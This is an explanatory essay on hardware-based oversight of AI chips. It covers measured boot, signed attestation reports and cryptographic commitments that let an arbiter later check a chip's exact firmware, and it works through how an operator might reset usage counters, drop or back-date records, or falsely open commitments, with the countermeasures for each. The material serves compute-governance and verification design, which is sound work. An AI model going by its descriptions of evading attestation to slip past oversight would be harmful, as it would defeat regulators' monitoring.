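# Sealed commitments to exact chip measurements that can be opened in a dispute

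## What does a chip report about itself, and what is lost when it reports only a property?

A sealed commitment to a chip measurement is a short cryptographic record that fixes which firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip's own hardware) and settings a chip had loaded at a given time. It doesn't reveal them, but an authorized party can uncover them later and check that nobody has altered them. The idea belongs to a group of proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that no agreement to restrict dangerous AI development is viable without verification, and that protected hardware can supply evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever runs the machines. TEEs are trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that can prove to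 outsiders which software they started with.

Companies may not want outsiders to know exactly what their chips have loaded, so some designs let a chip report only a property, such as "the usage counter is active", and keep the details private. This protects the company but makes it harder to investigate the company later.

### Measurements and measured boot

Software can't reliably report its own condition. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes the problem that led the computer industry to put a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), into most business PCs. Malicious software that gains the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off, so a computer needs a place outside its main memory to record what it has loaded. AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the calculation for AI, have the same need, and NVIDIA's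 H100 has an on-chip component for this, as Gloria Z notes.

This component records measurements. A measurement is a hash of the firmware or settings, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit gives an entirely different one, so the string identifies the file exactly without containing it. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, a list for one of the company's network chips, includes a 64-byte hash of a piece of firmware, another of the firmware configuration, and a plain version number.

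A hash identifies a file exactly only as long as nobody can construct two different files with the same hash. SHA-1, the hash function in earlier TPMs, was designed so that doing this would take at least 2^80 attempts. By 2013 Osborn and Challener put the figure nearer 2^61.5, and the TPM specification was being revised to let manufacturers change the hash function.

A chip takes its measurements in a chain while it starts up, a process called measured boot. The first piece of code to run is one that nobody can overwrite. It hashes the second piece, stores the result in a special register and only then lets the second piece run. The second piece does the same for the third, and so on up to the operating system. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend it:

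new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If the register starts at zero and three stages have the measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, it ends at H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). If an attacker has replaced the second stage, the first stage hashes the replacement and extends the register with the result before the replacement runs. The attacker's code can then add further measurements, but it cannot remove its own. To bring the register to the value of a clean start, it would have to find an input that hashes to a string fixed in advance, which would take an impractical amount of computing.

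Measured boot differs from the better-known secure boot, in which the firmware checks that the next piece of code carries a valid signature before running it. The difference matters for oversight because two releases from the same manufacturer, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, will both pass a signature check but have different measurements.

The first code to run on a chip cannot be measured, because nothing runs before it. This code and the hardware that stores and signs the measurements form the root of trust, the small part of the chip that everyone has to trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

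### The signed report

Attestation sends the measurements to a remote party, the verifier, which checks the report. The verifier first sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key that should never leave the chip, and software on the machine passes the signed report back. The party whose conduct is in question may control that software, but the software cannot change the report without invalidating the signature, and it cannot substitute an old report, which would contain an old nonce. The verifier also needs a chain of certificates that ties the key to a genuine chip from the manufacturer. Without it, Gloria Z points out, the verifier knows only that some key signed the hash.

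The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware releases. NVIDIA says its build process generates the reference values for its graphics processors along with each new driver and each new VBIOS, the firmware that starts the processor. An IETF wiki page reproduces some entries from NVIDIA's public catalogue, each with a product and a release in its name, such as driver 535.104.05 for the GH100. Anyone who matches a measurement to one of these entries therefore knows which release the chip is running. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of such a check, including whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, and the driver version in plain text.

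A verifier that keeps these reports has a dated but incomplete history of what every chip had loaded. A nonce proves that the chip signed recently, but the measurements may date from a start-up long before, as Birkholz and colleagues warn. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, objected in 2004 that an attacker who exploits a bug after start-up can change a running system while the recorded hashes stay the same. A hash also identifies a program without describing how it behaves. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, returns to this point for firmware and software that the owner keeps secret. A verifier who has only the hash can confirm that something with that hash is running, but has to trust the supplier about how it behaves.

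Oversight of AI chips involves five parties, but the IETF document covers only a device and those who query it, and does not provide for disputes.

| Party | What it does | Nearest role in Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Measures what it loads and signs reports about itself | Attester |
| Operator | Runs the chips, and is the party under oversight | None |
| Verifier | Sends nonces and checks the routine reports | Verifier |
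| Certifier | Examines a firmware release and signs a statement that it has a certain property | Reference value provider, in part |
| Arbiter | Sees the exact measurements when someone disputes a claim | None |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, Intel describes a set-up with two independent verifiers, its own service and NVIDIA's, in which NVIDIA checks graphics processors it made itself.

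### Why report a property instead

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a machine should attest to what it does, not what it consists of. They used "property" to mean, roughly, an aspect of a platform's behaviour that matters for some requirement, such as strict separation between running programs. Under property attestation, the chip reports only that the platform has such a property.

The certifier links a hash to behaviour by examining a release and issuing a property certificate, which is a signed statement that the measurement S has the property P. In the simplest design, the security chip receives the demanded property, the certificate and the verifier's nonce. It checks the certifier's signature, checks that the S in the certificate equals the measurement in its own register, and checks that the certified property is the one the verifier asked for. If all three checks pass, it signs P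 and the nonce. The chip uses S only for the comparison and does not include it in the signed message.

Their reasons concerned PCs and the companies that might one day request reports from them. A full report reveals the machine's exact hardware and software to the recipient and any eavesdropper, which saves an attacker the work of finding out. Birkholz and colleagues still warn that knowing a device runs a weak firmware version helps an attacker target it. A full report also lets the recipient discriminate between systems. Sadeghi and Stüble imagined film or music providers that would deal only with mainstream systems and shut out Linux, or large vendors that would agree among themselves to do so.

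The remaining reason is the verifier's workload. Two years later Chen, Landfermann and colleagues pointed out in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* that the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with patches, compiler options and software versions. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 combinations, each with its own hash, and a verifier would have to know which ones to trust. The researchers added that in nearly all practical cases the verifier is not really interested in the exact configuration.

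These arguments apply fairly well to AI accelerators, though the owner's wish for secrecy probably matters more there than it did for home computers. Imamura starts with a developer who will not disclose a proprietary program to the party checking it, and Gloria Z lists the need to audit software without exposing proprietary techniques among the obstacles to using protected hardware for oversight.

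Sadeghi and Stüble made secrecy a design requirement in 2004. The verifier should learn nothing about a machine's configuration (non-discrimination) and should not be able to tell that two reports came from the same machine (unlinkability). A regulator that has to add up the work of individual chips would presumably have to give up unlinkability but could keep non-discrimination, the requirement that causes problems later.

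### Ten thousand chips and one flawed release

In an invented example, an operator runs 10,000 accelerators, and a regulator requires a working usage counter on each one. The counter totals the chip's computation, and the regulator compares these totals with the operator's declarations. Three firmware releases, A, B and C, are in use. A certifier has examined all three and certified that the counter is active in each. Once a day, every chip answers a fresh nonce with a signed report that contains the property "usage counter active" but no measurement. After six months, the regulator, which is also the verifier, holds about 1.8 million reports, all valid.

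Then someone finds a flaw in release B that lets the operator reset the counter. The regulator wants to know which chips ran B, and on which days, because only those totals are in doubt. It has no record of this because, by design, reports from chips running A, B or C have the same content.

Each chip had a valid certificate for the firmware it had loaded, so none misreported anything, but the certifier had made an honest mistake about one release. Chen and colleagues expected such mistakes, and they note that certifying bodies are commonly liable for intentional misbehaviour but not for weaknesses they failed to detect. Their protocol lets a verifier demand proof that a chip's configuration is not on a list of withdrawn ones, and the regulator could put B on such a list at once. But a fresh check shows only what the chip is running now. If the operator moved all its machines to C the day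 before, all 10,000 pass, including any whose counter went back to zero in the spring.

With full attestation, the regulator could have searched its files for one hash and found the chips and dates within minutes. With property attestation, it can treat every chip as suspect or ask the operator for its maintenance records. Those records may well be honest, but the operator wrote them, could have edited them since, and has an interest in what they show. Because property reports don't identify the firmware, the regulator can't recheck old reports when a certificate turns out to be wrong.

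Under the proposed remedy, the chip's daily report includes the property and a commitment to the chip's exact measurements. A commitment is a value that fixes the measurements without revealing them, so that someone can check them against it later. The regulator files the commitments and learns nothing from them unless they are opened. When someone discovers a flaw like the one in release B, an arbiter, perhaps a court or an inspector, can demand the measurements for the chips and dates in question, together with the opening values, the secret random numbers that prove what each commitment contains. The arbiter checks the measurements against the commitments on file and looks for the hash of release B. If the operator has changed a measurement since the report, the check fails.

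Sadeghi and Stüble describe an earlier suggestion for disclosing a computer's configuration only in a dispute. A bank and its customer sign a contract about the property that the customer's computer must have. The computer encrypts its configuration so that only a trusted third party can read it, and the TPM signs the encrypted value. If the customer later accuses the bank, a court or the TPM's manufacturer decrypts the value and sees whether the customer was using the correct banking software. Sadeghi and Stüble found a serious fault in this arrangement, which is that the bank cannot check that the computer has the promised property until somebody decrypts the value.

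In the manuals for this technology, "sealing" means encrypting data so that a machine can decrypt it only while its measurements show that it is in a particular state. Microsoft's BitLocker, an example from Osborn and Challener, seals the key to a computer's disk in this way, so that the disk stays locked if malicious software has altered the start-up code. A sealed commitment instead hides the measurements themselves, and it can be opened with the opening value whatever firmware the chip is running by then.

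## How can a chip commit to an exact measurement without revealing it?

A commitment needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody who holds only the commitment can work out the measurement inside it. Binding means that nobody can open it to any measurement other than the one the chip put in. The operator needs hiding because the regulator keeps the commitments on file for years, and the regulator needs binding because an operator whose chip ran release B may later want to claim that it ran release C.

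The root of trust makes the commitment, and everyone already relies on it to measure honestly. But by the time of a dispute, someone else, perhaps the operator, may hold the opening value. The commitment must therefore be binding against whoever holds that value, even if the chip is honest.

### Guessing a plain hash

The simplest approach is for the chip to hash its measurements together and report the result. An attacker can't reverse a good hash function, but can find the measurements by hashing every possible input, because the list is short. Suppose a manufacturer has released 300 firmware images for a product and its settings allow 2,000 combinations. A laptop can hash all 600,000 candidates in about a second, and the one that matches the chip's report reveals both the release and the settings. The attacker can get the firmware values from a public catalogue of reference values, like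 NVIDIA's.

The OpenWallet Foundation's *selective disclosure mechanics* illustrates the attack with a person's age. If the age lies between 18 and 100, an attacker needs at most 83 hashes to find it. More generally, Imamura states that a hash conceals a file only if the file is unpredictable enough to resist guessing. A developer's secret program usually is. An operator that writes its own firmware is therefore better protected than one that installs the manufacturer's releases.

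The same input always produces the same hash, so even if nobody can guess the input, the regulator could see which chips share a release and on which day the operator changed it. If the manufacturer announces a flaw in release B on Monday and 4,000 chips report a new value on Tuesday, the regulator can guess that they were running release B.

### Adding a salt

The usual remedy is for the chip to draw a random number, called a salt, and hash it together with the measurements:

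C = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the measurements and r is the salt, which is also the opening value. To open the commitment, its holder discloses m and r, and the arbiter hashes them and compares the result with C. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard for digital credentials that lets holders reveal some entries and hide others, also uses salted hashes to stop recipients from guessing the hidden entries.

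According to the OpenWallet Foundation's summary, that standard requires salts to be unpredictable, contain at least 128 random bits and never be reused. With 128 bits, an attacker has to try up to 2^128 salts, about 3 × 10^38, for each of the 600,000 candidates. Not reusing salts stops the regulator from matching records with one another. For the same reason, the IETF standard requires new salts for every credential in a batch, even when the contents are identical.

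A weak random number generator undoes this protection. If a faulty chip could produce only about a million different salts (2^20), the laptop that hashed every candidate in a second could try every combination of salt and candidate in about twelve days. Whoever certifies the chip therefore has to examine its random number generator as well as its firmware.

To cheat on binding, the operator needs a different m and r that hash to the same C. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, gives the number of attempts needed for two attacks on an n-bit hash. Finding a collision, which is any two inputs with the same hash, takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, or 2^128 for a 256-bit hash. Finding an input that matches a hash already on file takes about 2^n, or 2^256 for 256 bits.

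Which figure applies depends on who chooses the salt. If the operator's software supplies it, the operator can search in advance for a collision, a pair of salts that give releases B and C the same commitment. If the root of trust draws the salt after taking the measurements, the operator can't prepare in advance and faces the attack that takes more computation. This is a strong reason to generate salts inside the root of trust, because old hash functions tend to fail at collisions first. Researchers have produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, while Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful attack that recovers an input from any hash function recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. They also suggest combining several hash functions so that the result stays collision-resistant as long as one of them does. A manufacturer and a foreign regulator could then each nominate a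 function they trust.

### Pedersen commitments

The other common construction replaces the hash with arithmetic on remainders. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, introduced it as part of a method for dividing a secret among several people. It uses two large primes, P and Q, where Q divides P − 1, and two numbers, g and h, whose powers each run through the same Q values when one keeps only the remainder after division by P. To commit to m, the chip picks a random r between 0 and Q − 1 and computes

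C = g^m h^r mod P

where "mod P" means the remainder after division by P. Opening again means disclosing m and r.

With toy numbers, let P = 23, Q = 11, g = 3 and h = 2, and let the chip commit to m = 5 with r = 7. Then 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and 2^7 = 128, which also leaves 13. Their product is 169, which leaves 8, so C = 8. Many other pairs give 8 too:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
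|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r that gives C = 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Every possible m has exactly one matching r, and the chip picked r at random, so an observer who sees the 8 has no reason to favour any m over another. More computing power doesn't help, since even an observer with the complete table can't tell which m the chip committed to. Pedersen proves the same for primes of any size.

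The table is also a list of false openings, and the operator must not be able to compute it. The key to it is the number e for which h^e = g, called the discrete logarithm of g to the base h. In the toy case e = 8, because 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. Anyone who knows e can switch from m to any other value m′ by setting

r′ = r + e(m − m′) mod Q

For m′ = 6 this gives 7 + 8 × (5 − 6) = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The check works because 3^6 leaves 16, 2^10 leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8. An arbiter who receives m = 6 and r = 10 will accept them.

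With P = 23, anyone can find the logarithm e by trial. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method finds it in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Pedersen also proves the converse, that anyone with two different openings of one commitment can compute e. For example, (5, 7) and (6, 10) give (5 − 6) / (10 − 7) = 7 modulo 11, and 3^7 leaves a remainder of 2, which is h. Opening one commitment in two ways is therefore as hard as finding e. An operator who showed two parties different openings of the same commitment would give them proof that it knew e.

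Chen and colleagues built their 2006 protocol for property attestation on this commitment. The security chip draws r and commits to the hash of the platform's configuration. It then signs the commitment together with the verifier's nonce, a random number of its own, and the values g, h, P and Q. Because the signature covers those four values, nobody can later claim that the chip used others. The chip then passes r to the software on the machine, which raises the question of who should hold r.

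The protocol's P has 1,632 bits, so each commitment takes 204 bytes, compared with 32 for a 256-bit hash. Newer versions use elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematical group, and need only about 32 bytes. With Pedersen's arithmetic, a machine can prove facts about m, such as that a certifier has approved it, without disclosing m. Such proofs are also possible with a salted hash but take much more computing.

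### Choosing g and h

A committer who knows e can open a commitment to any value, so nobody must know it. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol.

A flaw in an electronic voting system built by Swiss Post and the software company Scytl shows how a Pedersen commitment can fail to bind. Its servers shuffled encrypted votes, and each had to prove that it had not altered any, using a version of the commitment with many generators in place of g. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, read the published code and found that each server made its own generators by raising a fixed number to random exponents. Anyone who knows those exponents can open commitments falsely, so binding depended on the program erasing them from memory.

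The three researchers used the exponents to produce proofs that passed verification even though the votes had changed. They concluded that no change to the audit could have detected this. They saw no sign of intent and thought the code looked like a mistake by people who did not fully understand the mathematics. Haines, Lewis and colleagues traced failures in the same system to mistaken implementations of cryptographic components in *How not to prove your election outcome*.

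Lewis and colleagues recommend computing the generators from the output of a hash function, so that nobody picks an exponent. They also recommend that every verifier repeat the computation. Swiss Post and Scytl reportedly did this by following a procedure in the 2013 edition of NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, which NIST has since replaced.

For AI chips, the manufacturer would probably write g and h into the firmware. A manufacturer who knew e, or an employee who sold it, could let an operator open every commitment from that product line as release C without the arbiter noticing. A regulator can prevent this by recomputing g and h from a public text before accepting the first report.

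### Unlimited computing power and quantum computers

Pedersen commitments hide unconditionally, meaning no amount of computing reveals m, but they bind only as long as discrete logarithms are infeasible to compute. An earlier scheme by Paul Feldman, which Pedersen calls the dual of his own, has the opposite strengths. It publishes g^x, where x is a random number and a few of its bits carry the secret. Each g^x corresponds to a single x, so nobody can open it in two ways, but anyone able to compute the logarithm can read the secret. Feldman's scheme also fits only a few bits into each exponent, so a 256-bit measurement would need dozens of exponents. No commitment can both hide and bind unconditionally. The toy table shows why, because if every m fits C, false openings exist, and unlimited computing will find one.

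A salted hash has not been proved unconditionally secure, either for hiding the measurement or for preventing the chip from changing it later. If the arbiter accepts only 128-bit salts and the 600,000 known candidates, there are about 2^147 possible openings and 2^256 possible hash values. If the hash function behaves like a random one, which nobody has proved, a given commitment almost certainly has only one valid opening. An attacker with unlimited computing could then find that opening and learn the measurement.

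A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms quickly using Peter Shor's algorithm. An operator who had one could open any Pedersen commitment, even one filed years earlier, to any measurement, but the true values would stay secret permanently. With Feldman's scheme, anyone who had one could read the old measurements, but nobody could falsify them. Hash functions would be weakened less, because the best general quantum search takes roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts. That cuts 2^147 guesses to about 2^74, and a 256-bit salt would restore the security margin.

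For oversight, losing binding seems worse than losing hiding. If hiding fails in ten years, the regulator learns which firmware a company ran, but if binding fails, the records are no longer evidence. The salted hash is therefore probably the better default, with Pedersen commitments used where the chip has to prove something about the measurement m. A chip could also file both a Pedersen commitment and a hash of the pair (m, r), and the arbiter would require any opening to match both. Hiding would then depend on the hash function as well.

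### What the record has to contain

A commitment fixes only what the chip put into it, so it can't settle a dispute about anything left out. The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a 2025 standard for the signed reports that devices make about themselves, has fields for a boot count, measurements and the results of comparing them with reference values, among others. The fields in a report depend on its use. For disputes over AI chips, seven items seem necessary, and leaving out any one gives the operator grounds to contest the evidence.

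| Item | Dispute that arises without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of every firmware component | The main firmware was sound, but nobody can tell what a secondary processor on the chip had loaded |
| Settings | The firmware was an approved release, but its configuration may have switched the usage counter off |
| Chip identity | The operator opens a record from a clean chip in place of the suspect one |
| Boot counter | The operator restarted the chip twice in one day and denies the start-up in between |
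| Time of start-up and time of signing | The parties disagree about which days the record covers |
| The verifier's random number (nonce) | The operator may have collected the record on an earlier day, when the chip was in a better state |
| Property claimed | The operator says the chip reported only that its firmware was genuine, never that the counter was active |

The record needs both a measurement time and a signing time because a fresh signature can cover old measurements. The IETF standard provides separate timestamps for that reason. It also warns that if a component's report is sent with the main report but not tied to it, an attacker can substitute a good report from another device.

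Only the hashes and settings have to stay hidden. The regulator sees the other items anyway, so they can stay in plain text, as long as the chip signs them together with the commitment. The regulator should also fix the exact format in advance, because the same facts written in two layouts give different hashes, and an operator could blame a failed check on formatting.

The IETF standard already allows something close to a sealed commitment. A device may sign only the hash of part of its report, with the contents delivered separately. But this hash has no salt, so the guessing attack works on it. A designer could fix this with a profile, a document that sets the standard's options for a particular use. A profile can define new fields, and one of these could hold a random salt.

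### Opening one component alone

In the dispute over release B, the arbiter needs the hash of the firmware that runs the usage counter. If a single salted hash covered the whole record, the arbiter would have to see everything else in it, including settings that the operator may have good reason to protect.

A chip can commit to exact measurements without revealing them by using a Merkle tree. The chip gives each entry its own salt and hashes the two together. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. For a record with 64 entries, the number of hashes falls from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The chip signs the root, which serves as the commitment to the whole record.

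To open one entry, its holder discloses the entry, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each of the six levels. The arbiter hashes the entry with its salt, joins the result with the first neighbouring hash and hashes again, then repeats this for the other five levels. The final hash should match the signed root. The six neighbouring hashes take up 6 × 32 = 192 bytes. Philippe and colleagues designed a tree of this kind for a state's declaration of its nuclear sites, so that inspectors could see one site at a time.

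Each entry needs its own salt because every opening discloses a neighbour's hash. Suppose the whole record used one salt, and the entry next to the counter firmware held a setting with 2,000 possible values. Opening the firmware entry would give the arbiter the salt and the neighbour's hash, and the arbiter could then find the setting by trying at most 2,000 values. The chip doesn't need to store 64 separate salts, because it can derive each one from a single secret seed and the entry's number.

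Every component should also have a fixed position. Otherwise the operator could present the hash of the network firmware as that of the counter firmware. Unused positions should hold salted dummies, because the number of entries, or the presence of a particular one, can reveal information such as a customer's purchase of an optional module. The IETF credential standard recommends decoys in such cases.

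### Preventing dropped and back-dated records

An operator with one embarrassing record might try to lose it. Chaining makes the gap visible. Each time the chip makes a record, it includes the hash of its previous one, and its signature covers both:

record n = (commitment, plain-text items, H(record n − 1))

If record 212 goes missing, record 213 still contains the hash of record 212, which doesn't match the hash of record 211. Philippe and colleagues propose linking periodic declarations in the same way, and point out that this binds the signer to its entire history.

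The chip has to make a record at every start-up, whether or not the regulator has asked for one. Otherwise an operator could load release B after the morning report, reset the usage counter, and return to release C before the next one. The chip needs a little permanent memory for the latest hash and the boot counter, and the operator must not be able to restore that memory to an earlier state. The regulator can't tell from the chain alone that its newest record is missing, but will notice the same day if the daily nonce goes unanswered.

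The nonce also limits back-dating, because the chip can't sign it before the regulator sends it. If the regulator sends it at 9:00 and has the answer at 9:01, the chip signed it within that minute, whatever the operator's clocks show. The time of a start-up during the previous night can't be determined as precisely, but its record lies in the chain between two reports whose times can.

The operator may also distrust the regulator's files, since an official could delete a record and accuse the operator of never having sent it. One safeguard is a log that lets people add entries but not change or remove them. Imamura describes such a service, which records claims about software and gives a receipt for every entry. The regulator could also build a Merkle tree over each day's 10,000 commitments and publish the root. Proving that one chip's commitment is in the tree takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.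 Once the March roots are public, nobody can add a record for March.

Published roots also protect old records from new attacks. A quantum computer able to break Pedersen commitments could also forge the signatures that most chips use now, but a forged report would not match a root published years before. If the hash function itself weakens, Philippe and colleagues propose that the declaring party regenerate its commitments with a stronger combination. A chip can't regenerate commitments for firmware it no longer runs, but the regulator can hash the whole log with a newer function and publish the result while the old function is still sound.

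None of this takes much storage. If 10,000 chips each start once a day for five years, they produce 18.25 million commitments of 32 bytes each, or about 584 megabytes. Signing each commitment with a 96-byte signature, a common size today, adds about 1.8 gigabytes. Signatures from one of the standard schemes designed to withstand quantum computers are roughly 3,300 bytes each and would add about 60 gigabytes instead.

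## How does a verifier know that the hidden measurement has the reported property?

In the running example, the regulator receives the statement "usage counter active" and a commitment from every chip each day. Unless the two are tied together, an operator can take them from different chips. It could switch the counter off in modified firmware on one chip, commit truthfully to that firmware's hash, and attach a property report from another chip running approved release A. Opening the commitment would expose the fraud, but only if somebody had a reason to demand it. Until then, the regulator would have the same problem as the bank in the arrangement that Sadeghi and Stüble criticised, where the bank could not check its customer's computer until a third party decrypted the record.

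The regulator therefore needs to know, on the day of the report, that the measurement m inside the commitment has the reported property. The chip or an intermediary can check this, or the operator's software can prove it without revealing m.

### The chip checks the property itself

The most direct method is for the root of trust, which already holds m, to check a property certificate against m, as in Sadeghi and Stüble's simplest design. To add the commitment to that design, the root of trust also draws a random r, computes C = H(r ‖ m), and signs the property, C and the regulator's nonce together. A single signature has to cover all three, because with separate signatures the operator could combine a property from one chip with a commitment from another. The signed message should also identify the certifier's key. Otherwise, an operator that could load its own key into the chip could certify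 any property without the regulator noticing.

No one new sees m, and the regulator trusts only the root of trust and the certifier. But this adds code to the part of the chip that everyone has to trust. Security bugs are common in code that reads outside certificates, and a bug there could also corrupt the measuring and signing.

In *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (2008), Chen, Löhr and colleagues considered a chip that needs no certificates. The verifier sends the chip a nonce and a list of acceptable measurements. The chip signs the nonce, the list, and a bit that is 1 if its own measurement is on the list and 0 if it isn't. They preferred another design because a TPM has very little memory, so a long list would have to arrive in pieces. A Merkle tree would remove most of this difficulty. The regulator would send only the root of the tree, and the operator's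 software would supply the path from m to the root. For 300 releases, the chip would follow nine levels of hashes.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers a similar step for hiding a data centre's region. A rented virtual machine can prove that it runs in a genuine provider's data centre, but the certificates involved often reveal the region. According to the paper, the obvious alternative is to check the certificates inside the protected machine and release a single bit.

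The owner of a TPM 2.0 chip can already create a signing key that works only while the chip's registers hold approved values. A valid signature then shows that the machine was in an approved state without revealing which one. *BlindTrust* (2021) takes a similar approach, and its TPM implementation lets networked devices attest to each other without disclosing any configuration information. But such a signature contains nothing that an arbiter could later open to see the exact measurements.

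### An intermediary sees the measurement

*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) moves the check out of the chip and into a separate program, the verification proxy. The proxy sits between the machine and the verifier and runs an ordinary full attestation with the machine.

The verifier sends the proxy a nonce, the identity of the machine's signing key and a trust policy stating whose certificates it accepts. The proxy forwards a nonce to the machine. If the machine trusts this proxy, it gets a signed report from its TPM and sends it with the start-up log over an encrypted channel. From these, the proxy works out which software the machine has loaded and looks up that software's property certificates from certifiers the verifier accepts. It then signs the properties together with the verifier's request, and the verifier never receives the measurements.

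Both the verifier and the machine's owner have to trust the proxy to report honestly, and the owner also has to trust it to keep the measurement secret. Even an honest proxy can leak information if the trust policy is too narrow. Poritz and colleagues warn that if the verifier trusts only one software vendor, any positive answer reveals that the machine runs only that vendor's software.

The 2004 design contains no commitment. If a designer added one by having the proxy compute C and sign it with the property, a dishonest proxy could commit to a measurement that the chip never had, and the arbiter would not detect it. It would be safer for the chip to make and sign C and send m and r to the proxy. The proxy would then recompute C, check the certificates for m, and sign a statement that the measurement inside C has the property. The proxy could still lie to the regulator about the property,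 but the chip's signature would fix m, so opening C would reveal that the proxy had signed the statement for an uncertified measurement.

Poritz and colleagues describe two places for the proxy. On a dedicated machine, it proves its integrity to both sides by full attestation. This is practical because only a few standard proxy configurations would exist. A company could run one on its firewall to hide the details of employees' computers from outsiders. An AI operator could do the same if the regulator can check the proxy's software.

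The proxy can also run on the machine it examines. A microkernel, a very small operating-system core, keeps it in a compartment separate from the rest. The verifier then checks the measurements of the proxy's compartment and never receives those of the other compartment.

A dedicated proxy for 10,000 chips would handle the exact firmware history of the whole fleet. If it kept that history, it could provide useful evidence in a dispute, but it would also be a good target for anyone who wanted the operator's secrets.

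### The operator's software proves it without showing the measurement

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces a verifier that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing anything else about them. Chen and colleagues based their 2006 protocol on one. The host, meaning the operator's software on the machine around the chip, does most of the work, leaving little for the chip.

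The certifier does its part in advance. It publishes the numbers Z, R₀, R₁, S and n, where n is the product of two primes that it keeps secret. To certify that the measurement m has the property p, it finds three numbers A, e and v such that

Z = A^e · R₀^m · R₁^p · S^v mod n

As far as anyone knows, finding them without the two primes is infeasible, so the three numbers work as a signature on the pair (m, p). The certifier gives them to the operator and can then go offline. Each report takes six steps:

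1. The regulator sends a nonce.
2. The chip draws r, computes the Pedersen commitment C = g^m h^r mod P, and signs C with the regulator's nonce and one of its own.
3. The chip hands C, r and the signature to the host.
4. The host disguises the certificate by picking a random w and replacing A with A·S^w and v with v − we. The equation still holds because the extra powers of S cancel, but the certificate looks different every day.
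5. The host proves that it knows m, r, e and v that satisfy both the certificate equation and the equation for C.
6. The regulator checks the chip's signature and the host's proof.

The toy commitment from earlier (P = 23, Q = 11, g = 3, h = 2, m = 5, r = 7, C = 8) shows how step 5 works. The host picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and computes T = 3^2 × 2^3 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. It hashes T together with the nonces and the other public values to get a challenge, say 4. Its answers are s_m = 2 + 4 × 5 = 22 and s_r = 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. The regulator checks that 3^22 × 2^31 leaves the same remainder as T × C^4, and both leave 6. The random numbers mask m and r in the answers. The host can't choose the random numbers to suit the challenge, because the challenge depends on T.

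In the full protocol, the same s_m must satisfy both this check and a matching check on the certificate equation. A host that committed to release B but used the certificate for release C would fail because it would need a different s_m for each check. The regulator also rejects an s_m that is too long, because the two equations use groups of different sizes and an overlong s_m could stand for a different measurement in each.

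The regulator holds a commitment that the chip signed, and the host holds m and r. To open the commitment, the host would only have to give m and r to an arbiter. Chen and colleagues don't include this step. Their model has a certifier, a machine and a verifier but no arbiter, and the host uses r only for its proofs and could delete it afterwards. Sealed commitments would therefore need no new cryptography beyond the 2006 protocol, only rules about who keeps r and who may ask for it.

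The regulator would have to keep the host's proof as well as C. The chip's signature doesn't cover the property, which is used only as an input to the hash that produces the challenge, so without the proof an operator could later deny having claimed it. With the paper's parameters and a 2,048-bit chip signature, a full report is about 1.3 kilobytes, so the 1.8 million reports in the example would take up about 2.3 gigabytes.

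The operator has to trust the host to keep m and r secret. The regulator doesn't have to trust the host to tell the truth, but does rely on the chip, the certifier, and the difficulty of two mathematical problems. An operator with a large quantum computer could solve both problems and forge certificates.

Other proofs could replace the special signature. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a zero-knowledge proof that a certificate belongs to a list published as a Merkle tree. For AI chips, the certifier could publish the root of a tree of approved measurements, and the host would prove that the value in C is one of the leaves. *Privacy preserving remote attestation protocol* (George, 2021) blinds every entry in a machine's log of loaded software. It then uses a proof like the one in the toy example to show that a blinded entry matches software that is running. This method would suit records in which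 each firmware component has its own commitment.

### Whether a shipped security chip can sign a commitment

The 2006 protocol needs a chip that signs C instead of m. In 2008, Chen and colleagues wrote that the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, had not specified a command for this. TPMs could already do the arithmetic, so a firmware change would have been enough to add one.

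The present format has no place for such a commitment either. A TPM 2.0 signs a report called a quote. According to Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote*, it contains a clock with restart counts, the TPM's own firmware version, a field that the caller fills in, a list of registers and one digest of their contents. wolfSSL's *TPMS_QUOTE_INFO*, documentation from August 2026, likewise shows only a register selection and a digest in the part that describes the machine's state. Software could put C in the caller's field, but the TPM would sign it without checking what it contained.

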